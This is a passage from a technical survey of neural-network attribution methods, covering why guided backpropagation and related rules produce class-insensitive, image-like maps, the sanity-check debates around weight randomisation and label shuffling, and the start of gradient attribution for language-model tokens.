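The deconvnet works with max pooling because the switches partly replace the forward mask. An inactive unit outputs zero, so it can be the maximum of its pooling region only if no unit there is active. The switches therefore send the signal mostly to active units, whose filters on average point in the direction of their patches.

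The match is imperfect in two ways. If a whole region is inactive, unpooling still sends a signal to one of its positions. If several units are active, only the strongest receives a signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch produces the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures. Adding filters can make guided backpropagation's picture arbitrarily accurate but cannot remove the deconvnet's error.

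### Small filters and clear pictures

The theorem requires many filters. According to Nie and colleagues, the number needed to keep the error in the average filter below ε is roughly proportional to p/ε², where p is the number of weights in each filter. For 3-by-3 filters on a colour image, p is 27, and they estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed for an error below 0.1.

A fully connected unit has a weight for every value in the image, so p is 150,528 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, or 1,024 times the 147 weights of a 7-by-7 colour filter. A fully connected network should therefore need about a thousand times as many units to produce an equally clear picture. On this account, guided backpropagation produces clear pictures partly because convolutional networks use small filters.

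The researchers tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters of size 7 by 7, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Shrinking the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and raising the number of fully connected units to 70,000 improved the picture, but it was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with only 64 filters.

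Adding max pooling to the random convolutional network made the deconvnet's picture recognisable too, as predicted, and had little effect on the other two methods. Results were similar for VGG-16 with random weights, a much deeper network with max pooling. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the gradient gave noise.

These experiments are strong evidence that a clear picture does not show that the network has learned to recognize what is in the image. Guided backpropagation can produce a detailed picture of a cat from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about cats.

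### From random to trained networks

The theorem does not apply directly to trained networks, because their weights are neither random nor independent. Nie and colleagues offer a looser, two-part argument for these networks.

Guided backpropagation shows only part of the image. Trained first-layer filters mostly detect edges, and a patch without an edge may activate none of them, in which case guided backpropagation leaves it out. Later convolutional layers filter out more patches.

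The second part explains why the class makes little difference. Nie and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The two distributions were nearly identical and roughly Gaussian. They infer that backward passes from any two units in this layer give almost the same picture. Backward rectification makes every class score produce a positively weighted average of these pictures, and because the pictures are nearly identical, the average looks the same whatever the weighting.

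The last step is sound, but the inference from the distributions is weak. Units with weights (1, -1) and (-1, 1) have the same weight values but respond to opposite patterns. Similar distributions lead to similar pictures only if the weights are assigned to the features below almost as if at random. For trained networks, the argument therefore depends mainly on experiments.

In one experiment, researchers loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they included more trained convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Loading the layers after the first layer of the fifth convolutional block, including the fully connected layers, hardly changed the picture.

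They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in all the others. Randomising the first layer blurred the picture. Randomising the first layer of the third block kept the picture sharp but left much of the background visible, while doing the same in the fifth block kept it sharp and removed the background. The earlier layers thus had more influence on the picture than the later ones.

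Guided backpropagation on the trained network produced images much like the output of an edge detector that subtracts the value of each pixel's left neighbour from its own. However, the edge detector marked every change in brightness, while guided backpropagation left out some of the background. Tests on ResNet-50, a residual network, gave similar results with additional grid-like textures.

### What a change in the map proves

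For 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues chose two class scores at random and measured the distance between their maps, treating each map as a vector. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. They concluded that, of the three methods, only the gradient is class-sensitive.

The small distances are convincing evidence against the rectifying methods, because a map that hardly changes with the class cannot show why the network preferred one class to another. The large distances are weaker evidence in favour of the gradient, because two unrelated noise patterns are also far apart. The gradient maps of the random VGG-16 were still far apart, even though its classes had no meaning.

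This also helps resolve a conflict between the two studies. Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi in support of the gradient's sensitivity to class, but Mahendran and Vedaldi had found that the gradient picture depends very weakly on the chosen class unit. Both observations can be correct, because two blurry maps can look alike when they cover the same object, even if their individual pixels differ greatly.

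In another test, the researchers made a tiny adversarial change to a photograph of a panda, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. The rectifying methods therefore gave nearly the same explanation for two different decisions. Smilkov and colleagues had found that the gradient can also change greatly between almost identical images that the network classifies correctly, so the change in the gradient map does not prove that the map explained the new decision.

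### Alignment without Gaussian weights

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the explanation to a broader class of methods under weaker assumptions. Its framework covers guided backpropagation, RectGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and deep Taylor decomposition, a related method that also redistributes a score backwards. Zheng, Sang and Xu attribute the clear pictures to "negative filtering", the removal of negative signals during the backward pass. The remaining signal is a combination of the weights of active units, and this combination aligns with the input.

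In the example network at x = (2, 1), only h1 contributes positively to either class score, so RectGrad with a threshold of zero sends the same signal to the inputs for both classes.

One version of LRP keeps only positive contributions. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which describes many backward rules within a single framework, identifies this version with the rule used in deep Taylor decomposition. Starting from 1, the positive-only rule assigns everything to h1 and then to x1, so the map is (1, 0) for both classes. ε-LRP also keeps negative contributions, and in this network it equals gradient times input, which distinguishes the classes.

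Part of the alignment needs no assumption about the weights at all. Suppose that a patch y activates some filters and that each one gets a positive backward signal r_i. The dot product of the resulting picture with the patch is

(sum of r_i w_i) · y = sum of r_i (w_i · y),

and every term on the right is positive, because only active filters are included. The picture must therefore point at least partly towards the patch. Guided backpropagation gives (2, -2) in the example, and its dot product with (2, 1) is 2. But these two vectors are about 72 degrees apart, so a positive dot product doesn't guarantee a good likeness. The example network has only three hidden units, and it shows the loss of class information much better than the recovery of the image.

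A close likeness requires the sideways parts of the filters to cancel. For this, the weights need not be Gaussian. It is enough that filters are equally likely to point in any direction. Zheng and colleagues considered Gaussian, ring-shaped and uniform distributions of weights, and their effects are easy to compare for two-weight filters and the patch (2, 1):

| Distribution of the filters | Direction of the average active filter | Angle from the patch |
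|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | (2, 1) | 0° |
| Uniform on a ring around zero | (2, 1) | 0° |
| Uniform on a square around zero | (2.75, 1) | About 7° |
| Each weight either 1 or -1 | (1, 0) | About 27° |

In the last row, the first pixel is so much brighter that it alone determines whether a filter responds, and the second pixel disappears from the picture. Researchers met the same problem in one-bit compressed sensing, which tries to recover a signal from the signs of many weighted sums. A forward mask also records such signs. *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011) notes that its results hold for weights drawn from any distribution without a preferred direction, but not for weights of 1 and -1. With those weights, (1, 0, 0, ...) and (1, 1/2, 0, ...) give the same signs, however many sums one takes. This matters less for patches with many pixels of similar strength, where no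 single pixel determines every sign.

For Gaussian filters, the half of the active filters with the strongest responses contributes about 80% of the average's component along the patch. This helps explain why methods such as RectGrad, which discard units that contribute little, can still draw a recognisable object.

### Alignment through several layers

Zheng and colleagues also follow the alignment down through successive layers. When positive signals reach a layer's active units, the signal sent down tends to resemble the activations of the layer below. Rectification removes its negative values, and the process repeats at each layer until the signal reaches the pixels.

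For deep random networks, Nie and colleagues instead argued that the signal arriving at the first layer consists of approximately independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, so the result for a single hidden layer applies again. Their proof ignores the effect of any one weight on whether a unit is active, because each unit has many inputs. But this small effect, added up over many filters, redraws the image in the first layer. It should also make the signals in higher layers partly align with the activations there. Following this alignment through every layer accounts for the effect and makes the recovery of the image in deep networks easier to understand.

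The theory also predicts that changing a network's weights affects these maps less than one might expect, because different weights can align with the same input. Zheng and colleagues use this to explain why the methods are less sensitive to parameter randomisation. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) gives another explanation, that repeated multiplication by non-negative matrices drives the signal towards a single direction.

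### Information used or information redrawn

Nie and colleagues describe the pictures as image recovery that is "unrelated to the network decisions". Zheng and colleagues think the pictures show which input information the model uses. The two groups agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about what the alignment means.

The results from the partly trained VGG-16 give Zheng and colleagues some support. Training changed which parts of the photograph appeared in the guided backpropagation maps, and trained convolutional layers removed much of the background. Guided backpropagation also located objects far better than a fixed blob did. The maps therefore reflect something the network learned, and "unrelated" is too strong for trained networks.

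The random VGG-16 is a problem for their view. Its maps showed every detail of the photograph, although the network had not learned any task that would use them. For this network, the map can only show which information remains available in the pattern of active units. Trained fully connected layers may use some of this information and ignore the rest, but replacing their weights with random ones hardly changed the map.

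A map can also omit information that the network uses. In the example network, guided backpropagation discards h2, the only hidden unit that distinguishes A from B.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, ran two tests that help separate these possibilities. They took images that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, arranged them in 2-by-2 grids, and measured how much of a map's positive attribution fell on the image of the class being explained. In the first test, the whole grid could influence every class score. Guided backpropagation and the gradient both did poorly when they traced the score back to the pixels, and much of the attribution fell on images of other classes.

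In the second test, Rao and colleagues gave each image its own classifier output and cut every connection from the other images. Both methods were almost perfect, because no signal could reach a disconnected image. Guided backpropagation can therefore rule out parts of the input that cannot affect the output, but its map is a poor guide to which of the remaining parts support the chosen class. The plain gradient also did poorly in the first test, so avoiding backward rectification is not enough to locate the evidence for a class.

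Backdoors, which Zheng and colleagues used in some of their tests, allow a more direct check. A network with a backdoor gives a particular answer whenever a small trigger pattern appears in the image, so the experimenter knows what the network used. But a method that redraws edges would also draw a trigger with sharp edges, so finding the trigger in a map is not enough to show that the method identifies what the network used. A fair test would add a second pattern, just as sharp but irrelevant to the output, and check whether the map leaves it out.

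Two maps can also look alike even though the calculations behind them differ. *Playing the Network Backward* represents gradients and a family of LRP rules as distributions over paths through the network. It finds that these distributions can differ clearly between trained and randomised networks even where the pixel maps stay similar. For these methods, summing at the pixels can therefore hide differences inside the network. Guided backpropagation may hide some in the same way, but it also discards negative signals at each ReLU, and analysing the remaining signals cannot recover the discarded ones.

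The evidence best supports a position between the two views. In a trained network, the map shows roughly which image patterns the convolutional layers respond to and pass on, but little about how the network uses them to choose a class. A 2025 survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, similarly describes the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as having relatively high resolution but not distinguishing between classes.

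This matters when people read such a map as the reason for a diagnosis. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* defines a separate guided backpropagation map for every class score, so users can compare the maps of several classes for the same heart recording. If the maps are nearly identical, the highlighted waves may be ones that the network detects whatever the diagnosis.

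## Tests of whether a map depends on the model and the class

Guided backpropagation can produce a detailed map of a cat from a network with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned observations like this into two tests for any attribution method. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a map that stays the same when researchers replace those weights with random numbers cannot help them find faults in what the network learned. The tests only compare maps with one another, so researchers can run them without knowing the correct map.

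### Randomising the weights

In cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues gave the top layer of a trained network new random weights and recomputed the map for the same image. They then did the same with the top two layers, and so on until the whole network was random. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and divided into 17 blocks, and small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing).

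They compared the maps by eye and with four measures:

- The signed rank correlation (Spearman correlation) is 1 if two maps put all pixels in the same order, from most negative to most positive, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
- The absolute rank correlation does the same after removing the signs.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the averages, variances and correlation of small patches.
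- The HOG similarity compares the directions of the edges in each part of the two maps.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The measures did not always agree. On Inception v3, the SSIM for Grad-CAM was about as high as for guided backpropagation, so the conclusion that Grad-CAM passes is based on other evidence.

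The result for guided backpropagation also needs correcting, because the 2018 code had a bug that kept these maps identical after the early layers were randomised. Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*. In their runs on VGG-16, the maps stayed the same when the last layer was randomised and remained very similar when some convolutional layers were randomised too. The maps are therefore insensitive only to the weights of the later layers. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that randomising the first layer blurs the picture.

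In the example network, a map can look the same after the weights change. If class A's weights on the hidden units change from (2, -1, 3) to (1, -4, 2), the gradient at the input (2, 1) changes from (2, -3) to (1, -5). Guided backpropagation changes from (2, -2) to (1, -1), which looks the same once rescaled for display. With new weights of (-1, 4, 2), though, guided backpropagation gives a different map, (0, 4). In a network with only three hidden units, the result depends on the signs the new weights happen to have, whereas in a wide network these differences largely average out.

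### Shuffling the labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images and trained networks until they predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of those images. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than guessing on new images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images. A method that explains how a network connects images to labels should therefore give a different map for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

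| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | No visible change | Changed, but most of the digit stayed positive |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline stayed, signs changed | Outline stayed, signs changed |

Guided backpropagation's maps changed when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues were concerned that the new maps still looked plausible, so someone who saw only those maps could mistake them for sensible explanations.

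### The outline that comes from the input

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results in the weight test. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity also stayed fairly high, but the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

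Both methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, and this multiplier is the same for the trained and the random network. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by two unrelated lists of random numbers and found that the image's structure dominated both products, especially when much of the image was black.

An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), first reported that Integrated Gradients is insensitive to a network's parameters, but it compared only the absolute values of attributions. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the method's inventors, replied that the measurement had caused the result. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero from any network. These shared zeros count as agreement between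 maps. If two maps share zeros at 80% of their pixels and have unrelated positive values elsewhere, their rank correlation is about 0.98.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits using only the non-black pixels. The absolute rank correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. Multiplying the digits by random numbers gave nearly the same value, 0.42, so multiplying by the input accounts for the remaining correlation. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

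Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplier from Integrated Gradients. On Inception, the maps then looked random from the third stage of randomization onwards, and their SSIM was about half what it was with the multiplier. In a text classifier, the maps changed under randomization with or without the multiplier. Each word there is represented by a long list of numbers, and summing the attributions over that list lets positive and negative values cancel.

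These replies show that the values Integrated Gradients produces do depend on the network. But someone looking at a map without signs still sees mostly the input image. Sundararajan and Taly themselves called for more work on how viewers interpret such maps.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data, so it cannot explain a classification. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several saliency maps for the same photographs and found them strikingly similar. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the closest to the edge detector's output by SSIM, and they also changed least in the weight test.

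They traced part of the likeness to convolution itself, using a network with one random 3-by-3 kernel, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The same thing happens in one dimension. Slide the kernel (2, -1) along the pixels

1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5.

The weighted sums are 1, 1, 1, -3, 5, 5 and 5, so only the unit that straddles the edge is off. Each pixel away from the ends feeds two units, with weight 2 into one and -1 into the other. In a uniform area both units are active, and the derivative is 2 - 1 = 1. The last dark pixel loses the weight of 2 and gets -1, while the first bright pixel loses the weight of -1 and gets 2. The gradient at the six inner pixels is therefore

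1, 1, -1, 2, 1, 1,

which marks the edge, although the kernel has learned nothing.

This is the exact gradient, and it describes this small network correctly. A map's resemblance to the output of an edge detector is therefore weak evidence against it, and a network may have good reason to rely on an object's outline. The evidence against guided backpropagation is stronger because the edges in its maps stay in place when the later layers change. The comparison with an edge detector is mainly a warning to viewers, who can easily mistake an outline of the right object for the reason for the classification.

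### Explaining a different class

A more direct check of class sensitivity keeps the network unchanged and computes the map for a different class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf called this the random-logit test. They measured the SSIM between the map for an image's correct class and the map for a randomly chosen class. They used 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10.

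The two maps were almost identical, with an SSIM very close to 1, for most of the modified backpropagation rules tested, including the deconvnet, guided backpropagation, RectGrad, deep Taylor decomposition and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For the remaining methods, among them the gradient and DeepLIFT, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. Cascading randomization divided the methods into the same two groups.

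### Why products of non-negative matrices lose the class

The positive-only version of LRP, which deep Taylor decomposition also uses, passes relevance from each unit to the units in the layer below in proportion to their positive contributions. For a given image, each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass multiplies it by the product of these matrices.

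The columns of a rank-1 matrix are all multiples of one vector, so multiplying the matrix by any list of numbers gives another multiple of that vector. If the backward pass amounted to multiplying by such a matrix, changing the class could change the map's strength or sign, but not its pattern.

To see why the product approaches rank 1, suppose that every layer has two units. The first unit sends 0.7 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.3 to the second. The second unit sends 0.4 and 0.6.

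| Layers passed | Result when starting from the first unit | Result when starting from the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 10 | (0.571, 0.429) | (0.571, 0.429) |

Each extra layer mixes the two previous results in positive proportions, so both new results lie between the old ones. Here each layer multiplies the gap by 0.3, and after ten layers the starting unit makes no visible difference. Negative entries in the matrix can prevent this convergence. If its columns are (1, 1) and (-1, 1), the two results stay at right angles through any number of layers.

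*When Explanations Lie* proves the general result for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, provided that the limit has no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. The second condition rules out layers that pass relevance down without mixing it. Convolutional layers mix only neighbouring positions, so they converge more slowly than fully connected ones.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how close they come to full convergence, using a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They started with two random vectors at an upper layer, sent both down by the same rule, and recorded the cosine of the angle between them at each layer, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. All the modified rules they tested reached at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT and the basic version of LRP that equals gradient times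 input. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the median for positive-only LRP was above 0.999999.

DeepLIFT does not converge because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other as they pass back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. PatternAttribution, which builds on Kindermans and colleagues' idea of estimating patterns from data, also converged, although its matrices can contain negative entries. Sixt and colleagues supported this result with measurements but could only partly explain it.

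Using basic LRP in the fully connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional layers makes the maps depend on the class again. In VGG-16's maps, however, changing the class mostly makes whole regions brighter or darker and hardly changes the fine detail within them.

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, although that method's signals also aligned in these measurements. Guided backpropagation multiplies by ordinary weights, many of them negative, and then rectifies the signal, so its backward pass is not multiplication by a fixed matrix. It loses information about the class because rectification discards negative signals. In the example network, this loss happens in a single step, without a long product of matrices.

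### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images can decide the outcome of a test. A good map of a trained network should highlight the digit in an MNIST image, but a random network may also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else. The two maps can then agree even if the method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs, which often have one central object, may cause the same problem. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both what the network learns and which images the researchers use for the test.

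They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere different from a random one:

- In the half-digit task, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits, and the network had to say whether an image was complete.
- In the added-shape task, they placed a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing beside a digit. One network had to identify the shape and another the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy.
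- In the paired-image task, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the same group of five classes, which included espresso, so the network could ignore the other picture. It reached about 77% accuracy.

On all three tasks, both the gradient and guided backpropagation produced maps that looked clearly different for the trained and random networks. Both methods also highlighted the right object. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the weight test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

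Yona and Greenfeld's examples disprove the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but they are weaker evidence about whether it depends on the class. The baboon was never the answer in the paired-image task, so training could teach the convolutional layers to suppress baboons, and guided backpropagation reflects what those layers pass on. The task did not test two competing classes in the same image. When Rao and colleagues did so with grids of four images, much of the attribution fell on the wrong images. Yona and Greenfeld also judged their maps by eye, on a few examples.

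### What survives randomization from the top

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that the weight test ranks methods very differently from occlusion tests. They used three image classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each map, they replaced the highest-ranked patches of the image with a blurred version and recorded how far the class probability fell. According to the longer 2022 preprint, they did this with 30 patches per image over 1,000 ImageNet images. Blurring the patches ranked highest by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the probability much more than blurring those ranked highest by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation had done worse than all three of these methods in the weight test.

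One cause is that the weight test rewards noise. For a patch of two maps A and B, SSIM is the product of two fractions:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C1) × (2σ_AB + C2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2),

where μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C1 and C2 are small constants. For two unrelated noise patterns, σ_AB is about zero, so the second fraction is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that drew random numbers and ignored the network would get an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with explaining the model.

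The other cause is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of sky, no set of weights above them can make the score depend on it, and a correct map should leave the sky dark both before and after. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. The preprint proves that if one group of units is at least K times as active as another of the same size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group's total exceeds it with probability of at most

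1/2 - arctan(K)/π.

For K = 10 this is about 3%. A map that highlights the same regions before and after randomization may therefore be correct both times.

Skip connections in residual networks are a third reason that a model's behaviour can persist after randomisation, because they carry signals around the random layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. An accurate map should change little in such a case.

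Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the model, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They would use the weight test only to find out whether there is any effect at all. That is a sound limit on the test, but it does not explain guided backpropagation's poor result on the random-logit test. That test changes no weights, so the map cannot contain anything left over from a previous network. The occlusion result is also not strong evidence that guided backpropagation explains the class, because a map that finds the main object in a photograph will do well whichever class it is meant to explain. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring creates unnatural images and that altering images in other ways would give other results.

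### Revised tests since 2024

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) proposed two replacements for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that noise in the maps is not counted as a response to the model. This raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods considerably but hardly changed that of guided backpropagation. On VGG-16, the largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explained a small part of the gap.

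Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It measures the complexity ξ of a map as the entropy of its histogram, which is high when the attributions are spread evenly over many values. It then calculates the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

(ξ(random) - ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained).

By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. The reversal shows how much the ranking depends on the measure, but it is not a good reason to prefer guided backpropagation. A histogram records how often each value occurs but not where, so shuffling all the pixels of a map would leave its score unchanged. Hedström and colleagues found that every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods pass if any change is enough. In a separate check of the tests' reliability, the original test and both replacements mostly scored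 between 0.5 and 0.75, where 1 is a perfect score.

The weight test remains in common use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it with several variants. Studies from 2026 mostly use it as one check among others, with more carefully chosen measures. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the same criticism but still uses the test as a complementary check. After the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, maps from SplitLRP, one of the paper's own relevance methods, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

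A high cosine similarity can also be misleading, because maps without negative values can be similar by this measure simply because they share a general level of brightness. For example, the maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) rank their two pixels in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.995. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between an image classifier's built-in maps before and after randomization, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

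In *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains the weather model Aurora, randomising the weights reduced the energy of the saliency maps to less than a thousandth of its original value. Rescaling the maps from the original and randomised models to full brightness before comparing them would hide this drop.

*FedXCrop* (2026) shows why it helps to report each stage of the randomization. It tested a crop-disease classifier on 40 images of apple leaves. After the final classifier and the last block below it were randomized, the rank correlation was still 0.81 for SmoothGrad but only 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The SmoothGrad correlation fell to 0.32 when the next group of blocks was randomized, and to 0.26 when the whole network was. The SmoothGrad maps therefore seem to depend on what the middle layers learned and only slightly on the layers that choose the class. The paper instead concludes that low-level image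 structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, but image structure alone would have kept the correlation high.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares the explanations of a trained Earth-system model with those of randomised versions and, as a control, compares both with the input itself. If a trained and a random network give similar maps, this control helps show whether that is because both maps copy the input.

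### How much the gradient depends on the class

Mahendran and Vedaldi saw little class dependence in gradient maps, whereas Nie and colleagues measured a lot. The random-logit test gave a result in between, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.4 to 0.8 for the group of methods that includes the gradient.

Two maps can look alike to a viewer even when a distance computed on their signed values shows no similarity. Suppose the maps for two classes are independent noise, and in both the noise is three times as strong on the object, which fills half the image, as on the background. Pixel by pixel, the signed maps have a correlation of zero. Taking absolute values raises the correlation to about 0.26, because both maps are brighter on the object. Averaging those absolute values over blocks of 25 pixels, roughly as the eye does from far away, raises it to about 0.90. A viewer would therefore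 see two speckled pictures of the same object.

The weight test produced this kind of conflict for Integrated Gradients, whose maps kept the bird's outline while their signed ranking lost all correlation. The explanation is therefore likely, though unproven, for the gradient too. Mahendran and Vedaldi used AlexNet, and Nie and colleagues used VGG-16, so the networks may account for part of the difference. Settling the matter would require measuring signed, absolute and blurred similarity on the same maps.

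The gradient's poor results on Rao and colleagues' grids are consistent with Mahendran and Vedaldi's observation that changing the class alters the fine detail of a gradient map much more than the region it covers.

### Passing without explaining

Sarpong and Commey call the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient. A map of random numbers changes completely each time it is computed, even though it has no connection with the network. In Hedström and colleagues' experiments, such maps did not always rank last, even under the revised tests. Sarpong and Commey also credit Adebayo and colleagues with showing that the deconvnet fails the tests, but *When Explanations Lie* reported that result.

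Researchers can also design a method to pass these tests. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, noticed that for an image of a handwritten 3, gradient times input shows the same 3 for every class, with different signs. They proposed a competition between classes. A pixel with a positive value stays in the map only if no other class gives it a higher value, and a pixel with a negative value stays only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels become zero. In a random network with k classes, each class is equally likely to win a pixel, so about 1 - 1/k of the map becomes zero. A trained network's map keeps more pixels, so the method passes.

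In the example network, gradient times input gives (4, -3) for class A and (4, -5) for class B. The competitive map for A is (4, 0). It keeps the value for x1, where the classes tie, and sets the value for x2 to zero because B's is lower. But x1 adds the same amount to both scores, so it does not affect which class scores higher at this input. A scores higher only because x2, which the map removes, lowers B's score more than A's.

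## Gradient attribution in transformers and language models

Unlike the brightness of a pixel, a word cannot change by a small amount. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each one. The output has a gradient with respect to these numbers, but a small step away from one token's embedding does not generally reach another token's embedding, so the gradient describes changes that do not correspond to any real text.

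Most current language models are transformers. Their layers alternate between attention, which passes information from one token's position to another's, and fully connected networks called MLPs. At the last position, the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

### One number per token

An embedding can have thousands of entries, so each token has thousands of derivatives. Let x_t be the embedding of token t and g_t the gradient of the chosen output with respect to it. There are two common ways to reduce g_t to one number:

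norm: |g_t| = √(g_t1² + g_t2² + ...)

dot product: x_t · g_t = x_t1 g_t1 + x_t2 g_t2 + ...

The gradient's norm, |g_t|, measures how sensitive the output is to the token's embedding. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that moving the embedding by a small distance ε changes the output by at most about ε|g_t|, and that a step along the gradient achieves this. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is gradient times input, summed over the embedding's entries. It estimates the token's contribution compared with an embedding of zeros, and can be positive or negative.

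The two can rank tokens differently, as in this example with two-dimensional embeddings:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | (1, -3) | 3.16 | 0 |
| Second | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3 |

The first token has the larger norm but a dot product of zero, because its gradient is at right angles to its embedding. Neither number predicts the effect of replacing the token with another word. If the new word's embedding is (2, 3), the embedding changes by (-1, 2), and the first-order estimate of the effect is (-1, 2) · (1, -3) = -7.

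In some papers, "input times gradient" means a third quantity. Liu and colleagues multiply the embedding and gradient entry by entry and take the norm of the result. This gives 4.24 for the first token and 2.24 for the second, which reverses the dot product's ranking. The third quantity also depends on the coordinate system. If we rotate all the embeddings and adjust the model's weights to compensate, the model's outputs, the gradient's norm and the dot product stay the same. But if the rotation puts the first token's embedding on the first axis, its gradient falls on the second axis, and the third quantity drops from 4.24 to zero.

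### Choosing the output to explain

The simplest output to differentiate is the logit of one possible next token. Its gradient is ambiguous in the same way as the gradient of any class score. The gradient of the difference between two logits avoids this ambiguity and suits questions with two competing answers, such as whether the next word should be "like" or "likes". In translation, many continuations may be reasonable, so no single token or pair of tokens represents the prediction well.

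Liu and colleagues cover these cases with one formula. Let y be the hidden state at the last position, from which the model computes the logits, and let J_t be the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to x_t. For a chosen direction v,

influence of token t = |vᵀJ_t|.

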